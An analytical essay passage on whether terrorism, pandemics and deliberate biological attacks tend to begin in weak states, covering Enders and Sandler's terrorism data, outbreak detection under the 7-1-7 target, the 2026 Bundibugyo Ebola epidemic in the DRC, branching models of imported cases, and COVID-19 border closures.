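Supporters of the weakest-link argument can point to research on how terrorists respond when governments protect a target. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) analysed quarterly data from 1968 to 1988. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but kidnappings and assassinations rose. Fortifying embassies reduced sieges but increased assassinations. A systematic review summarised by Public Safety Canada also found that metal detectors reduce hijackings and may displace terrorists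 to other methods, though it found almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures.

These terrorists switched methods, but the weakest-link argument is about whether terrorists also switch countries. Rich countries tightened their security immediately after the September 11 attacks, which made it possible to test this. *Distribution of Transnational Terrorism Among Countries by Income Classes and Geography* (Enders and Sandler, 2005) uses a database of more than 12,000 transnational attacks since 1968. It estimates the usual pattern of attacks in low-, middle- and high-income countries, then checks whether that pattern changed after September 2001.

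They expected attacks to move to poor countries but found no general shift. Between the nine quarters before the attacks and the nine after, low-income countries' average share of incidents fell from 74% to 57%. The exception was attacks that killed or injured Americans, which rose from 2.6 to 9.4 per quarter, with low-income countries accounting for 4.8 of the extra 6.8. But low-income countries had about 70% of such attacks both before and after, so the rise looks more like a worldwide increase in attacks on Americans abroad than a move from rich countries to poor ones.

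Geography mattered more than income. Transnational attacks rose from about 5 to 15 per quarter in the Middle East and from about 8 to 13 in Asia, but fell from about 9 to 2 in Africa. Enders and Sandler think fundamentalist groups increasingly attacked Western targets close to home, where they had supporters and didn't have to cross a guarded border. Some of those attacks were in Saudi Arabia, a wealthy country.

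So attackers respond to defences, but they also care about where their friends are and what they can hit. Enders and Sandler still recommend that countries cooperate to strengthen weak links abroad. That advice may matter more for contagious weapons, because a terrorist who wants to bomb Washington has to get there, whereas a disease could spread there from elsewhere. An attacker planning an epidemic would therefore give up less by working far from the intended victims.

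A more basic problem with using any of these studies as evidence about catastrophe is that they count attacks, regardless of how many people each one kills. The average attack kills about one person. Before September 11, no terrorist attack had killed more than 500 people. That day's attacks killed almost 3,000, yet they appear in the database as four hijackings. It also isn't clear where they began, since Al-Qaeda's leaders were in Afghanistan, most of the hijackers were Saudi, and the planes took off from American airports. Statistics dominated by small attacks are a poor guide to where the next extreme one will start.

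### Where fast-moving pandemics begin

*Weak Links* divides infectious diseases into those always present in certain countries, such as malaria; those that spread around the world over decades, such as HIV; and those that can do so in weeks or months, such as influenza and SARS. The weakest states suffer terribly from many diseases of the first two kinds, but Patrick found no consistent relationship between a state's fragility and patterns of pandemics.

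One reason is that a disease needs travellers to spread quickly. A virus that appears in a region with few roads and no international flights may die out before it reaches a large city. Geography and ecology also matter, because new diseases tend to emerge where people are moving into areas rich in wildlife, whatever their government is like. Patrick concludes that the most likely sources of a pandemic are better-run countries that are well connected to the world economy but have a few serious gaps in how they are governed.

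Secrecy is one of those gaps. Patrick argues that China mishandled SARS, Indonesia avian influenza and South Africa HIV partly because their governments were not candid and resisted outside help. In 2006 Patrick had instead thought that lack of means was usually the bigger problem in epidemics. Patrick also thought then that epidemics could travel fairly easily from even the weakest states, as polio had just spread from Nigeria to Yemen, Saudi Arabia and Indonesia. If the later view is right, money for laboratories will only partly solve the problem, because a government that wants to hide an outbreak can ignore what its laboratories find.

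The two big respiratory pandemics since 2006 fit the later view quite well. American laboratories first identified the 2009 influenza virus in two children in California, when it was already spreading in Mexico. Doctors first detected COVID-19 in Wuhan, a Chinese city of about eleven million people with an international airport. The police there reprimanded a doctor who had warned colleagues about it. The United States, Mexico and China were all outside the bottom fifth of Patrick's 2006 rankings.

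But two pandemics can't establish much. Suppose the weakest fifth of countries produce a fifth of all pandemics. The chance that two in a row would start elsewhere is 0.8², or 64%, so the record would be unsurprising. If the weakest fifth produced four-fifths of pandemics, the chance would be only 0.2², or 4%. The two cases are therefore decent evidence against most pandemics starting in the weakest states, but almost no evidence that those states contribute less than their share.

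Uneven detection also distorts the record, since countries with good laboratories find diseases that others miss. HIV had been spreading in central Africa for decades before American doctors first described AIDS in 1981. It has since killed more than 40 million people, so any account of where global catastrophes begin should include it. Patrick also calls the 2014 Ebola epidemic, which began in three very poor countries recovering from war, a partial and worrying exception.

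### Where people have attempted biological attacks

Natural outbreaks may be a poor guide to deliberate ones. The few known attempts at biological attacks by non-state groups and individuals happened mostly in rich countries. In 1984 members of a religious movement in Oregon made 751 people ill, none of whom died. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attempted several biological attacks in the 1990s that killed nobody, then killed more than a dozen people in a chemical attack on the Tokyo subway. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at an American military laboratory had sent them. Al-Qaeda tried to develop biological weapons in Afghanistan before the American invasion, but no attack resulted.

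The United States and Japan are among the countries furthest from state failure. They also have many more trained scientists and well-equipped laboratories than Somalia, which is probably why the attempts happened in those two countries. As with pandemics, there are very few cases, and an abandoned attempt in a country with few police might never become known.

Most of these attempts failed or did limited damage. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, an essay on how AI could make such weapons easier to build, argues that Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of resources but failed because it did not understand the weapons it was working with, and that a sufficiently capable AI could supply the missing expertise. If so, the past record may be a poor guide to how often such attacks will succeed and where they will come from.

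### How AI could change the pattern

Patrick's argument depends on a trade-off for dangerous groups. In a weaker state, a group finds it harder to get what it needs but is less likely to be stopped. The table gives invented probabilities for a group trying to prepare an attack, first without AI and then with a model that makes up for some of what the group lacks. The group's chance of success is the chance that it gets what it needs multiplied by the chance that nobody stops it.

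| Type of country | Nobody stops the group | Gets what it needs | Succeeds | Gets what it needs, with AI | Succeeds, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed | 90% | 10% | 9% | 40% | 36% |
| Corrupt but working | 60% | 60% | 36% | 80% | 48% |
| Well governed | 10% | 90% | 9% | 95% | 9.5% |

Without AI, the corrupt but working country is by far the most dangerous, as Patrick would expect. AI makes the collapsed state four times as dangerous as before and the corrupt one only a third more dangerous. On these numbers, Patrick would still be right that the corrupt state is the most dangerous, and that would change only if AI raised the collapsed state's chance of supplying what the group needs above about 53%. But it would no longer be safe to ignore the weakest states.

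AI can give technical advice anywhere with an internet connection, but it can't provide reliable electricity, a laboratory or safe roads. Al-Qaeda's complaints about Somalia were mostly about money, communications and safety, and better technical advice would not have solved those problems. This suggests that Patrick's pattern will hold better for biological weapons than for hacking, where most of what an attacker needs is knowledge.

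A shortage of technical skill may also keep misuse rare in the poorest countries. The LessWrong essay *Will AI Resilience Protect Developing Nations?* warns that careless releases of AI models could harm these countries, but concedes that the shortage might reduce misuse in some places "to almost nothing".

One recent case suggests that this protection may not last. Lawfare describes a hacker whom security researchers traced to Addis Ababa in Ethiopia, which is also in the bottom fifth of Patrick's 2006 rankings. He seemed to have little skill and gave vague instructions, but he was quite successful because AI models did much of the technical work. He also had a computer, an internet connection and a LinkedIn profile, so he isn't typical of people in the poorest places. The protection probably still holds in regions where few people are online, but it will weaken as they get connected.

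War could weaken this case sooner. The LessWrong essay predicts that militants in civil wars may adapt advanced models for their own use, which would make misuse more common than local education levels would suggest. This fits Coggins's finding that, among failed states, those at war produce more terrorism.

AI could also make George's study less reassuring. Terrorists from failed states rarely crossed borders to attack other countries between 1995 and 2013, but someone who can do damage over the internet doesn't have to travel.

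Unlike a virus, a deliberate attacker can choose where to work. *AI Enabled Coups Will Happen First in Developing Countries*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that people will try out AI-assisted methods of seizing power in countries with few safeguards and then use them elsewhere. Other kinds of attack could follow a similar pattern. But terrorists could already choose their location, and George found that foreign terrorists did not gravitate to failed states. For that to change, AI would have to make failed states easier to work in, not just give attackers better technical advice.

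### Helping weak states for their own sake

Patrick thinks the best reason to help war-torn countries is the suffering of their people. The war in the Democratic Republic of Congo may have killed more than five million people between 1996 and 2008, but it had little material effect on the United States. At the end of 2016, war and persecution had driven 65.6 million people worldwide from their homes, and more than half of all refugees came from Syria, Afghanistan and South Sudan.

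A rich country's reason for helping others affects which countries it helps. If Patrick is right about where threats begin, a rich country that cared only about its own safety would concentrate on well-connected countries with corrupt or secretive governments, and might do nothing for the Central African Republic, where a country that cared about suffering might well start.

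## How far a disease spreads before a weak health system detects it

Pandemics may rarely begin in the weakest countries, but an outbreak that does begin in one could grow for weeks before anyone recognises it. By then it may be too big for the country to stop, and infected people may already have travelled abroad.

Getting from the first infection to a response usually takes five steps:

1. A patient seeks care. In a poor country the nearest clinic may be a day's walk away, or charge more than the family can pay.
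2. A clinician suspects something unusual. That is hard in places where fevers are common and malaria causes many of them.
3. A laboratory identifies the disease. Samples may have to cross the country, and the laboratory may lack the right test.
4. The government reports the outbreak. Officials may hesitate because other countries could respond by restricting trade and travel, as happened to southern Africa after scientists there identified the omicron variant of COVID-19, according to Think Global Health's *Could Economic Incentives Encourage Faster Outbreak Reporting?*
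5. Control begins. Health workers isolate patients and trace the people they met, which takes protective equipment, vehicles and a public willing to cooperate.

Most of these steps can't begin until the previous one ends, so the delays add up. If patients wait five days before seeking care, clinicians take a week to become suspicious and samples spend another week in transit, the outbreak has had nearly three weeks to grow.

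### Why a few weeks make such a difference

Suppose an outbreak starts with one case and the number of new cases doubles every five days. After t days, the current round of infections has 2^(t/5) cases. The last column of the table shows how many people health workers would have to find if each new case had 20 contacts.

| Days since the first case | New cases in the current round | Total cases so far | Contacts of the new cases |
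|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| 20 | 16 | 31 | 320 |
| 40 | 256 | 511 | 5,120 |
| 60 | 4,096 | 8,191 | 81,920 |

A district with 50 contact tracers who can each follow 20 people could cope with this outbreak on day 20 but not on day 40. So a country that is slow to detect an outbreak also faces a much bigger one, often with fewer staff.

Real outbreaks are less regular. Many die out by chance in the first few rounds of infection, and the others slow down as people become immune or avoid each other. The doubling time also matters a lot. If cases doubled every ten days instead of every five, there would be only 64 new cases on day 60.

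### How quickly countries detect outbreaks

The best-known standard is the 7-1-7 target, which public health experts proposed in 2021. It calls for a country to detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the responsible authorities within one more day, and complete seven early response actions within another seven days. An outbreak counts as detected when anyone first records it, even if nobody yet knows what the disease is. Laboratory confirmation is one of the seven response actions.

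Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, applied the target to 41 outbreaks and other health emergencies that occurred in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda between 2018 and 2022. The countries met the detection target in 54% of cases, the notification target in 71%, the response target in 49%, and all three in 27%. Government officials chose which events to include, partly based on whether good records existed, so the true figures may well be worse.

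The median time to detection was six days, but the slowest detection took 157 days. When cases grow exponentially, a few slow detections matter more than the typical one. In the doubling example, suppose a country detects one outbreak after five days and another after 45. The first outbreak has two new cases in the current round when it is detected, and the second has 512. An outbreak detected after 25 days, the average of the two delays, would have 32.

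Bochner and colleagues also asked officials what had caused the delays. The most common obstacle to detection, accounting for 12 of the 41 they listed, was that health workers did not know about the disease or did not suspect it. Slow laboratory confirmation accounted for four. This suggests that training nurses and doctors could save more time at this stage than buying laboratory equipment, though doctors who suspect a disease still need a laboratory to test for it.

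Poor countries can detect outbreaks fairly quickly. Liberia, where annual income is about $800 per person, built the 7-1-7 target into its national reporting system in 2024. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* (Jetoh, Yeabah and colleagues, 2026) examined 134 events there over the next eighteen months. Liberia met the detection target in 71% of them, the notification target in 98%, and all three targets in 43%. But 81 of the 134 events were mpox, which health workers were presumably already looking for, so the results are weaker evidence of how quickly Liberia would detect an unfamiliar disease.

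Neither study includes a rich country, so they don't show how much slower weak health systems are than strong ones. Resolve to Save Lives' *7-1-7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in 5 countries* summarises studies of 1,680 outbreaks in Cambodia, Liberia, South Sudan, Thailand and Zambia, and concludes that no health system meets the target every time. Weak systems seem very likely to be slower on average, but the best evidence of how badly detection can fail comes from individual epidemics.

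### Ebola in West Africa and Nigeria

Clinicians in West Africa misdiagnosed Ebola for months after it appeared there in 2013, and governments were slow to coordinate a response even after they knew what it was, according to *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, a study of Thailand. The disease spread from Guinea to Liberia and Sierra Leone. By the time the epidemic ended in 2016, it had caused about 28,600 cases and more than 11,000 deaths, almost all in those three countries.

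In July 2014 a sick man flew from Liberia to Lagos, a Nigerian city of more than ten million people. Doctors first treated him for malaria, then suspected Ebola and kept him in hospital despite pressure to let him leave. Tests confirmed the disease within days. Officials borrowed staff and an emergency centre from Nigeria's polio campaign and followed up nearly 900 contacts. Nigeria had 20 cases and eight deaths in total.

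Nigeria stopped its Ebola outbreak even though it was in the bottom fifth of Patrick's 2006 governance rankings, so a country can be weak overall and still stop a dangerous outbreak. But its doctors had an easier task than those in Guinea, because they knew that Ebola was spreading in Liberia and that their patient had just come from there. The first clinicians in Guinea had no reason to expect a disease that the region had hardly ever seen.

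### How the 2026 epidemic went unnoticed

The Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) has more experience of Ebola than any other country. It declared its seventeenth outbreak on 15 May 2026, in Ituri, an eastern province with gold mines, armed conflict and busy borders with Uganda and South Sudan. The cause was the Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the virus behind the West African epidemic.

Akem and Oben (2026), in *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease*, reconstructed the first weeks of the outbreak from official documents, but the earliest patient they could identify was probably not the first. According to Semafor's *Ebola spread undetected for months, WHO says* (2026), the Africa director of the World Health Organization (WHO) said in August that genetic sequencing dated the start of the outbreak to February, and that clinicians had mistaken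 some early cases for malaria or typhoid. Estimates of when an outbreak began can easily be wrong by several weeks.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| February | The outbreak probably began |
| 24 April | The earliest known patient, a health worker, fell ill |
| 5 May | Reports of unexplained deaths in the mining town of Mongbwalu spread on social media and reached WHO |
| 8 May | Provincial authorities received an official notification |
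| 14 May | A laboratory in the capital, Kinshasa, found an Ebola-type virus |
| 15 May | Sequencing identified it as Bundibugyo, and the government declared an outbreak |

Detection took 11 days from 24 April and official notification another three, so the DRC narrowly missed the first two targets. If the count starts in February instead, detection took more than two months.

Modellers at Imperial College London estimated that the DRC might have had between 400 and 800 cases by 17 May. Laboratories had confirmed eight by the declaration on 15 May. If the outbreak grew from one case to the estimated size in three months, cases doubled about every ten days. Health workers would then have faced 50 to 100 cases if the outbreak had been detected a month earlier. The DRC has contained outbreaks of about that size before. WHO (2026) lists 59 cases in the country's previous Bundibugyo outbreak, in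 2012, and 64 in an Ebola outbreak that the country ended in three months in 2025.

Health workers had at least one good chance to notice the outbreak sooner, when four of their colleagues in Mongbwalu died within four days. In *DRC's Ebola Lessons* (2026), a column for Health Policy Watch, Mukesh Kapila argues that these deaths should have alerted WHO and others immediately, because malaria and typhoid mostly kill patients, while diseases like Ebola also kill the people who care for them. *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* describes four earlier reports, from March and April, of illnesses in the region resembling haemorrhagic fever, though it is not clear that any of them belonged to this outbreak.

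The laboratory in Bunia, Ituri's capital, then tested 20 samples with the standard Ebola test, and all were negative because the test was designed for a different species of the virus. Staff had to send samples to Kinshasa for broader testing. A negative result can be worse than no result if it leads doctors to stop suspecting Ebola, although in this case the investigation continued.

The government declared the outbreak one day after the Kinshasa laboratory had an answer. The DRC therefore seems to have lost almost no time to government secrecy, which Patrick's later work blamed for letting epidemics spread. Its problem was that nobody knew what there was to report. Better laboratories and training could plausibly have helped with that, but they might have done little in a country determined to hide an outbreak.

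### Why the outbreak kept growing

Early detection is useful only if a response follows. On 27 May the laboratory in Ituri received 73 samples and analysed three that day. A week earlier, people frightened by rumours about the disease had set fire to two treatment tents at a hospital while six patients were receiving care. Inspectors had scored one health centre at 7% for its precautions against infection.

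The response was still far behind three months later. Kabasele, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Notes from the Field*, report that health workers were finding about 11 contacts for each confirmed case in August, when they needed at least 20. In July, the last month with data, only 15% to 20% of new patients were already on a list of contacts. The rest had caught the disease from someone the tracers had missed, or had been left off a known patient's list. 59% of deaths were happening outside treatment units, often where relatives or neighbours could be infected.

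Some of this would have been difficult in any country. There is no licensed vaccine or specific treatment for Bundibugyo, so health workers had to rely on isolation, contact tracing and safe burials. These methods depend heavily on trust and access to people, which are both scarce in a war zone.

The epidemic is now the second largest Ebola outbreak on record. On 17 November WHO's Director-General reported more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths to the committee advising him on the emergency (WHO, 2026). WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) lists 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths in eight provinces by 2 December. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention has said that the true toll is probably about three times the official one, according to ABC News' *Scientists warn of weakening health systems and urge stronger outbreak detection* (2026).

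The confirmed total is no longer doubling every few days or weeks. WHO had counted 5,794 cases by 26 August, and the total has since risen by about 70 a day. This could mean control measures are having some effect, or that laboratories can't confirm cases any faster. WHO still describes transmission as "high and sustained".

The DRC notified WHO on the day it confirmed Ebola, whereas notifications in West Africa in 2014 often took weeks. In allAfrica's *Ebola and Africa's Preparedness Dividend* (2026), Ahmed Ogwell cites this improvement and concludes that Africa's system for catching and containing Ebola is working. Reporting did improve, but the DRC already had well over 5,000 cases when the article came out in early September, so the conclusion about containment is hard to accept.

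### How much conflict and aid cuts contributed

Fighting in Ituri has kept surveillance teams from travelling, delayed samples and made contacts hard to follow up, and some contacts died before anyone could isolate them. Ituri also has more than 270,000 displaced people, who are hard to trace.

Kapila doubts that this explains most of the failure. He cites research on the 2018–20 Ebola epidemic in the same region that found no significant short-term correlation between violence and how fast the disease spread, and only a modest one over the whole epidemic. The closest available estimate of the share of outbreaks caused by conflict is 12%, for cholera in the DRC. These figures are limited evidence, because cholera spreads very differently from Ebola and counts of violent incidents may miss lasting effects like distrust of officials. Kapila says nobody can systematically separate the causes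 with the data now available.

The effect of aid cuts is also uncertain. In early 2025 the United States ended about 83% of the programmes run by USAID, its development agency, which had paid for disease surveillance, laboratories and sample transport in many poor countries. *The cost of blind spots* (Mirugwe, 2026) argues that the loss of these programmes probably slowed the detection of Ebola in the DRC, but calls the evidence circumstantial. No published data show which activities in the eastern DRC stopped, or how well the area detected outbreaks before and after. Defenders of the cuts reply that many programmes were inefficient and that outbreaks start mainly for local reasons.

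Mirugwe compares the delay with outbreaks reported in WHO's African Region between 2017 and 2019. The median time to detection was eight days, and the middle half of outbreaks took between two and 28 days to detect. Mirugwe says the delay in 2026 was well outside this range. But the 20 days between the first known symptoms and the laboratory result are within it, so the comparison supports the argument only if the outbreak began much earlier, as the sequencing suggests. Even then, the comparison can't show that aid cuts caused the delay. More money might have got samples to Kinshasa sooner, but the standard test would still have missed Bundibugyo.

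The evidence that lack of money slowed the response is somewhat better. The DRC director of the charity CARE said that with proper funding, protective equipment would have been ready on the first day, but instead "we started with nothing and lost 10 days" (allAfrica, *Ebola Spread Raises Fresh Urgency for Africa's Domestic Health Funding*, 2026). CARE depends on donations and so has an interest in saying this, but its claim is specific and concerns something it saw directly. If cases were doubling every ten days, that delay could have doubled the size of the outbreak.

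### Why so few cases spread abroad

Early in the epidemic, WHO rated the risk as very high for the DRC but low for the world as a whole, according to UN Geneva (2026). So far that looks right. Some infected people did cross borders:

- **Uganda** confirmed its first case on the day that the DRC declared the outbreak. It had 20 cases in all, and two people died. *National Ebola preparedness policy architecture and health system readiness* reports that 14 of the first 19 had caught the disease elsewhere.
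- **Kenya** confirmed its first imported case in early October and reported a death.
- **France and Germany** had a few imported cases, among travellers in France and among health workers evacuated to Germany for treatment, according to *Ebola Virus Disease in the Era of One Health and Global Preparedness*.

Uganda's success is the most informative, because it borders Ituri and is also a poor country. At the end of May its health workers were following 436 contacts, about 48 for each confirmed case, while the DRC had listed about 21 per case. This was easier for Uganda because it had far fewer cases, and it also benefited from the DRC's laboratory work. But Uganda's first patient had spent three days in a Kampala hospital and died before anyone tested his stored sample for the virus. Formal border checks could not catch everyone, since some of the people who brought the disease to Uganda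 had used unofficial routes.

The epidemic is strong evidence for the local exposure claim, that people in weakly defended countries suffer most. More than 6,000 people have died in the DRC, compared with two in Uganda. The epidemic is much weaker evidence for the spread claim, that harm which begins in such a country will reach well-defended ones. The West African epidemic also spread little beyond Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. Seven other countries had only 36 cases between them, 20 of them in Nigeria.

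Slow detection makes international spread more likely. Suppose one infected person in a thousand flies abroad before doctors diagnose them. In the earlier example, where the outbreak doubles every five days, there is about a 3% chance that somebody has taken the disease abroad by day 20, when there have been 31 cases. By day 60, about eight people will have done so.

What happens next depends mainly on the disease. People catch Ebola through direct contact with the bodily fluids of someone who is ill or has died, and patients are not usually infectious before symptoms appear. A hospital that recognises the disease can therefore protect its staff and prevent further spread. If people could spread a virus through the air before they felt ill, the same eight travellers might start several new outbreaks before any of them saw a doctor.

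COVID-19 spread that way. Doctors in Wuhan noticed it within about a month of the first known case, much sooner than the DRC seems to have noticed Bundibugyo, but it still reached almost every country. A slow health system is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a pandemic. It would matter most for a disease between these two, which a prompt response could stop but a response a few weeks later could not.

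### If someone released a pathogen deliberately

A deliberate release could be easier or harder to detect than a natural outbreak. If many people were infected at once, the outbreak would skip the early rounds with only a few cases. In the doubling example, an outbreak that began with 16 cases would be 20 days ahead of one that began with a single case. But 16 people arriving at hospitals with the same strange illness would be much more noticeable than one.

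An altered pathogen might cause unfamiliar symptoms or fail to show up on routine tests. The tests in Bunia missed even a natural virus that scientists have known about since 2007. Laboratories that can sequence whatever is in a sample depend less on guessing the right disease, but many weak health systems have few of them or none outside the capital.

Doctors would also have to consider a disease they would not expect to occur naturally there. In 2001 a doctor in Florida suspected anthrax on the day the first known victim of the letter attacks reached hospital, although the disease was extremely rare in the United States. A clinic that treats fevers as malaria because it cannot test for anything else would probably have missed the case.

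A health system can also detect an outbreak without recognising it as an attack. American health officials quickly noticed the food poisoning in Oregon in 1984, but at first they blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers. It took about a year to establish that members of a religious movement had caused it. Doctors can treat patients and limit the spread of a disease without knowing that someone released it, but until the police know, the people responsible are free to try again.

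## Whether well-prepared countries can protect themselves once a disease is spreading

A disease that has spread unnoticed in one country usually reaches others through a few infected travellers. Whether they start an epidemic depends partly on how many arrive, but mostly on how many people each case infects in the new country. Governments can reduce arrivals by restricting travel, and reduce transmission by finding and isolating cases quickly.

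### Why the reproduction number matters more than the number of travellers

Even when the reproduction number, R, is well above 1, some people infect nobody, so a single imported case may not start an epidemic. A branching model, which treats an outbreak as a family tree of infections, gives the chance that it won't. The model assumes that cases infect people independently, that R stays the same, and that there are always plenty of people left to infect. The simplest version also assumes that an infected person has a constant chance per day of infecting somebody and of recovering.

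In that version, the next thing an infected person does is either infect somebody, with probability R/(1 + R), or recover, with probability 1/(1 + R). Call q the chance that a chain of infections starting from one case eventually dies out. If the person recovers first, the chain is over. If they infect somebody first, there are now two cases, and the chains from both have to die out, which has probability q². So:

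q = 1/(1 + R) + q² × R/(1 + R)

The solutions are q = 1 and q = 1/R. When R is above 1, the correct solution is q = 1/R, so an imported case starts a lasting chain with probability 1 − 1/R. The chance that at least one of n imported cases starts a lasting chain is 1 − (1/R)ⁿ.

| R in the receiving country | 1 imported case | 5 imported cases | 50 imported cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
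| 1.1 | 9% | 38% | 99% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 67% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

At R = 3, cutting imported cases from 50 to 5 makes almost no difference. But pushing R down to 0.9 makes a lasting chain of infection impossible, however many cases arrive. The country would still have small outbreaks. Each imported case would lead to an average of 1/(1 − R) cases, counting itself, which is ten at R = 0.9 and two at R = 0.5. Fifty imported cases would therefore lead to about 500 cases at R = 0.9 or 100 at R = 0.5, and a good health system could probably handle either.

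The table overstates the danger from a few imported cases if a small minority of people cause most infections. If nine infected people in ten infect nobody and the tenth infects thirty, R is still 3, but the chance that one imported case starts a lasting chain of infection is just under 10% instead of 67%. For five imported cases the chance is 39%, and for fifty it is still above 99%.

Travel restrictions mostly delay a disease's arrival rather than prevent it. If cases abroad double every five days, a ban that stops nine in ten infected travellers delays the disease by log₂10, or 3.3, doublings, which is about 17 days. A ban that stops 99% delays it by about 33 days. The delay could be much longer if the epidemic abroad peaks before enough cases get through, but that requires stopping nearly all infected travellers.

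### How much time travel restrictions have bought

Air traffic predicts how soon a disease will arrive better than geographic distance does. In *The Hidden Geometry of Complex, Network-Driven Contagion Phenomena*, Brockmann and Helbing (2013) replaced geographic distance with "effective distance". If a fraction P of the passengers leaving one place go to another, the effective distance between them is 1 − ln P. It is 3.3 for a destination that receives 10% of the passengers and 7.9 for one that receives 0.1%. Where there is no direct flight, it is the sum of the effective distances along the shortest route.

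Epidemics that look chaotic on an ordinary map spread outwards at a fairly steady speed when measured this way. *Saving Human Lives* (2014) explains that anyone who knows the speed can estimate when the disease will reach each airport and work backwards to find where an unnoticed outbreak began.

By this measure, a place with few flights, like Ituri, is far from almost everywhere, so other countries should get more warning of an outbreak there than of one in Wuhan. But the measure is logarithmic, so it is hard for a government to add much distance by policy. Cutting a route's share of passengers by 90% adds only 2.3 to the distance, whether the route was busy or quiet.

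Models of COVID-19 travel restrictions mostly found that they delayed the spread briefly. China stopped travel out of Wuhan on 23 January 2020, after the virus had reached other Chinese cities. *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread* (Chinazzi et al., 2020) estimated that the ban slowed the spread within mainland China only modestly. The ban initially reduced the number of cases reaching other countries, but the model projected that this number would start growing again within two or three weeks. Cutting up to 90% of the remaining traffic would have had little effect unless people also became less likely to infect each other.

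Other models reached similar conclusions. *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters*, a review, reports that the Wuhan travel ban delayed the virus's arrival elsewhere in China by two or three days. One of the models it covers estimated that restrictions on travel from China would delay arrival by 11 days in Africa and nine in South America, the longest delays of any region. In a model of the 2009 influenza pandemic in Hong Kong, described in *Lessons from past pandemics*, cutting air travel from infected regions by 99% would have delayed the peak by up to two weeks, and restricting land travel from China as well would have delayed it by about three and a half weeks. Neither a 90% nor a 99% cut would have made the epidemic more than 10% smaller.

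Measures inside a country did more. Tian and colleagues, in *An investigation of transmission control measures during the first 50 days*, found that the Wuhan travel ban came too late to keep the virus out of 262 cities. But the epidemic in the surrounding province, Hubei, peaked on 4 February, less than two weeks after the ban. Far too few people had caught the virus for immunity to explain the peak, so they credit the closure of public transport and entertainment venues and the ban on gatherings. In the branching model's terms, these measures pushed R below 1.

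### Countries that kept COVID-19 out

A few governments combined both approaches. They closed the border almost completely, quarantined the people they let in, and used lockdowns and contact tracing to eliminate outbreaks that got past quarantine. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (Boyd, Baker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five places that clearly followed this strategy: Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan. It compares age-adjusted excess mortality (deaths above what earlier trends would predict) in 193 countries and territories in 2020 and 2021.

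The five places averaged 2.1 fewer deaths per 100,000 people than normal, while the rest averaged 166.5 more. Border quarantine in Australia and New Zealand failed several times, but their health systems were ready to trace the cases that escaped, and people were willing to stay at home.

Four of the five are islands, and islands did much better overall, with 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 compared with 194.3 elsewhere. Among islands that closed their borders completely, those that stayed closed for longer had lower mortality (a correlation of −0.62, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Among non-islands that closed their borders completely, the correlation was only −0.13, which could easily be chance. A country with long land borders and thousands of lorries crossing them every day can't seal itself off as easily as New Zealand, which kept its border closed to most foreigners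 for 709 days.

But a country did not need to be an island to protect itself, and being an island was not enough. China kept infections to about one per thousand people until late 2021, and Mongolia, which lies between China and Russia, had fewer deaths than normal in 2020–21. Governance may explain part of the benefit of closing borders. Among the 19 islands with data on government corruption, longer closures were no longer associated with lower mortality at a statistically significant level once Boyd and colleagues adjusted for corruption.

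Some poorly prepared places also managed to protect themselves. Antigua and Barbuda scores only 30 on the GHS Index and Barbados 35, yet both had fewer deaths than normal. Among the poorest third of countries, the islands with longer closures had 12 excess deaths per 100,000 and those with shorter ones had 153. That comparison covers only 15 islands, and the data are doubtful. The estimate is exactly zero for each of the six Pacific jurisdictions with the longest closures, which looks more like a modelling assumption than a count of deaths. Still, it seems a remote country with weak hospitals could sometimes protect itself better than a well-connected one with excellent hospitals.

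### Whether preparedness saved lives

Early in the pandemic, countries that experts had rated as better prepared seemed to be doing worse. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) found a weak positive correlation of 0.31 between countries' GHS scores and their recorded COVID-19 deaths per million in the first half of 2020.

Timing partly explains this. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, looked only at the larger European Union countries and the United Kingdom. The correlation between their scores and recorded death rates was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021. The virus may have reached the busiest and best-connected countries first.

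Two other problems affect worldwide comparisons. Countries with good laboratories and death registers record more of their COVID-19 deaths, and they tend to have older populations, whom the virus is much more likely to kill. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both in 183 countries. They used estimates of excess deaths instead of recorded deaths, and divided them by the number of deaths each country would have had if its people had died at the same rate as Americans of their age. A country with 15,000 excess deaths and an expected 10,000 would have a ratio of 1.5.

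The correlation between GHS scores and excess mortality was slightly positive (0.11) before the age adjustment and negative (−0.39) after it. When Ledesma and colleagues also accounted for national income, each extra five points on the index was associated with a mortality ratio 0.21 lower. The population-weighted average ratio was 1.79, so ten extra points would mean roughly a quarter fewer excess deaths for an average country.

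This result depends heavily on who estimated the deaths. Ledesma and colleagues used figures from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), an American research centre. With estimates from WHO or *The Economist*, the relationship disappeared. For countries scoring below 40, IHME's estimates were generally two to three times WHO's. Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the WHO and *Economist* estimates rely too much on recorded deaths, and studies of bodies in Africa suggest that official figures there missed about nine in ten COVID-19 deaths. But IHME also had to use a statistical model for almost every country in sub-Saharan Africa, because few of them register most deaths. If the model predicts more deaths in countries with weak institutions, it could create some of the relationship that the study found.

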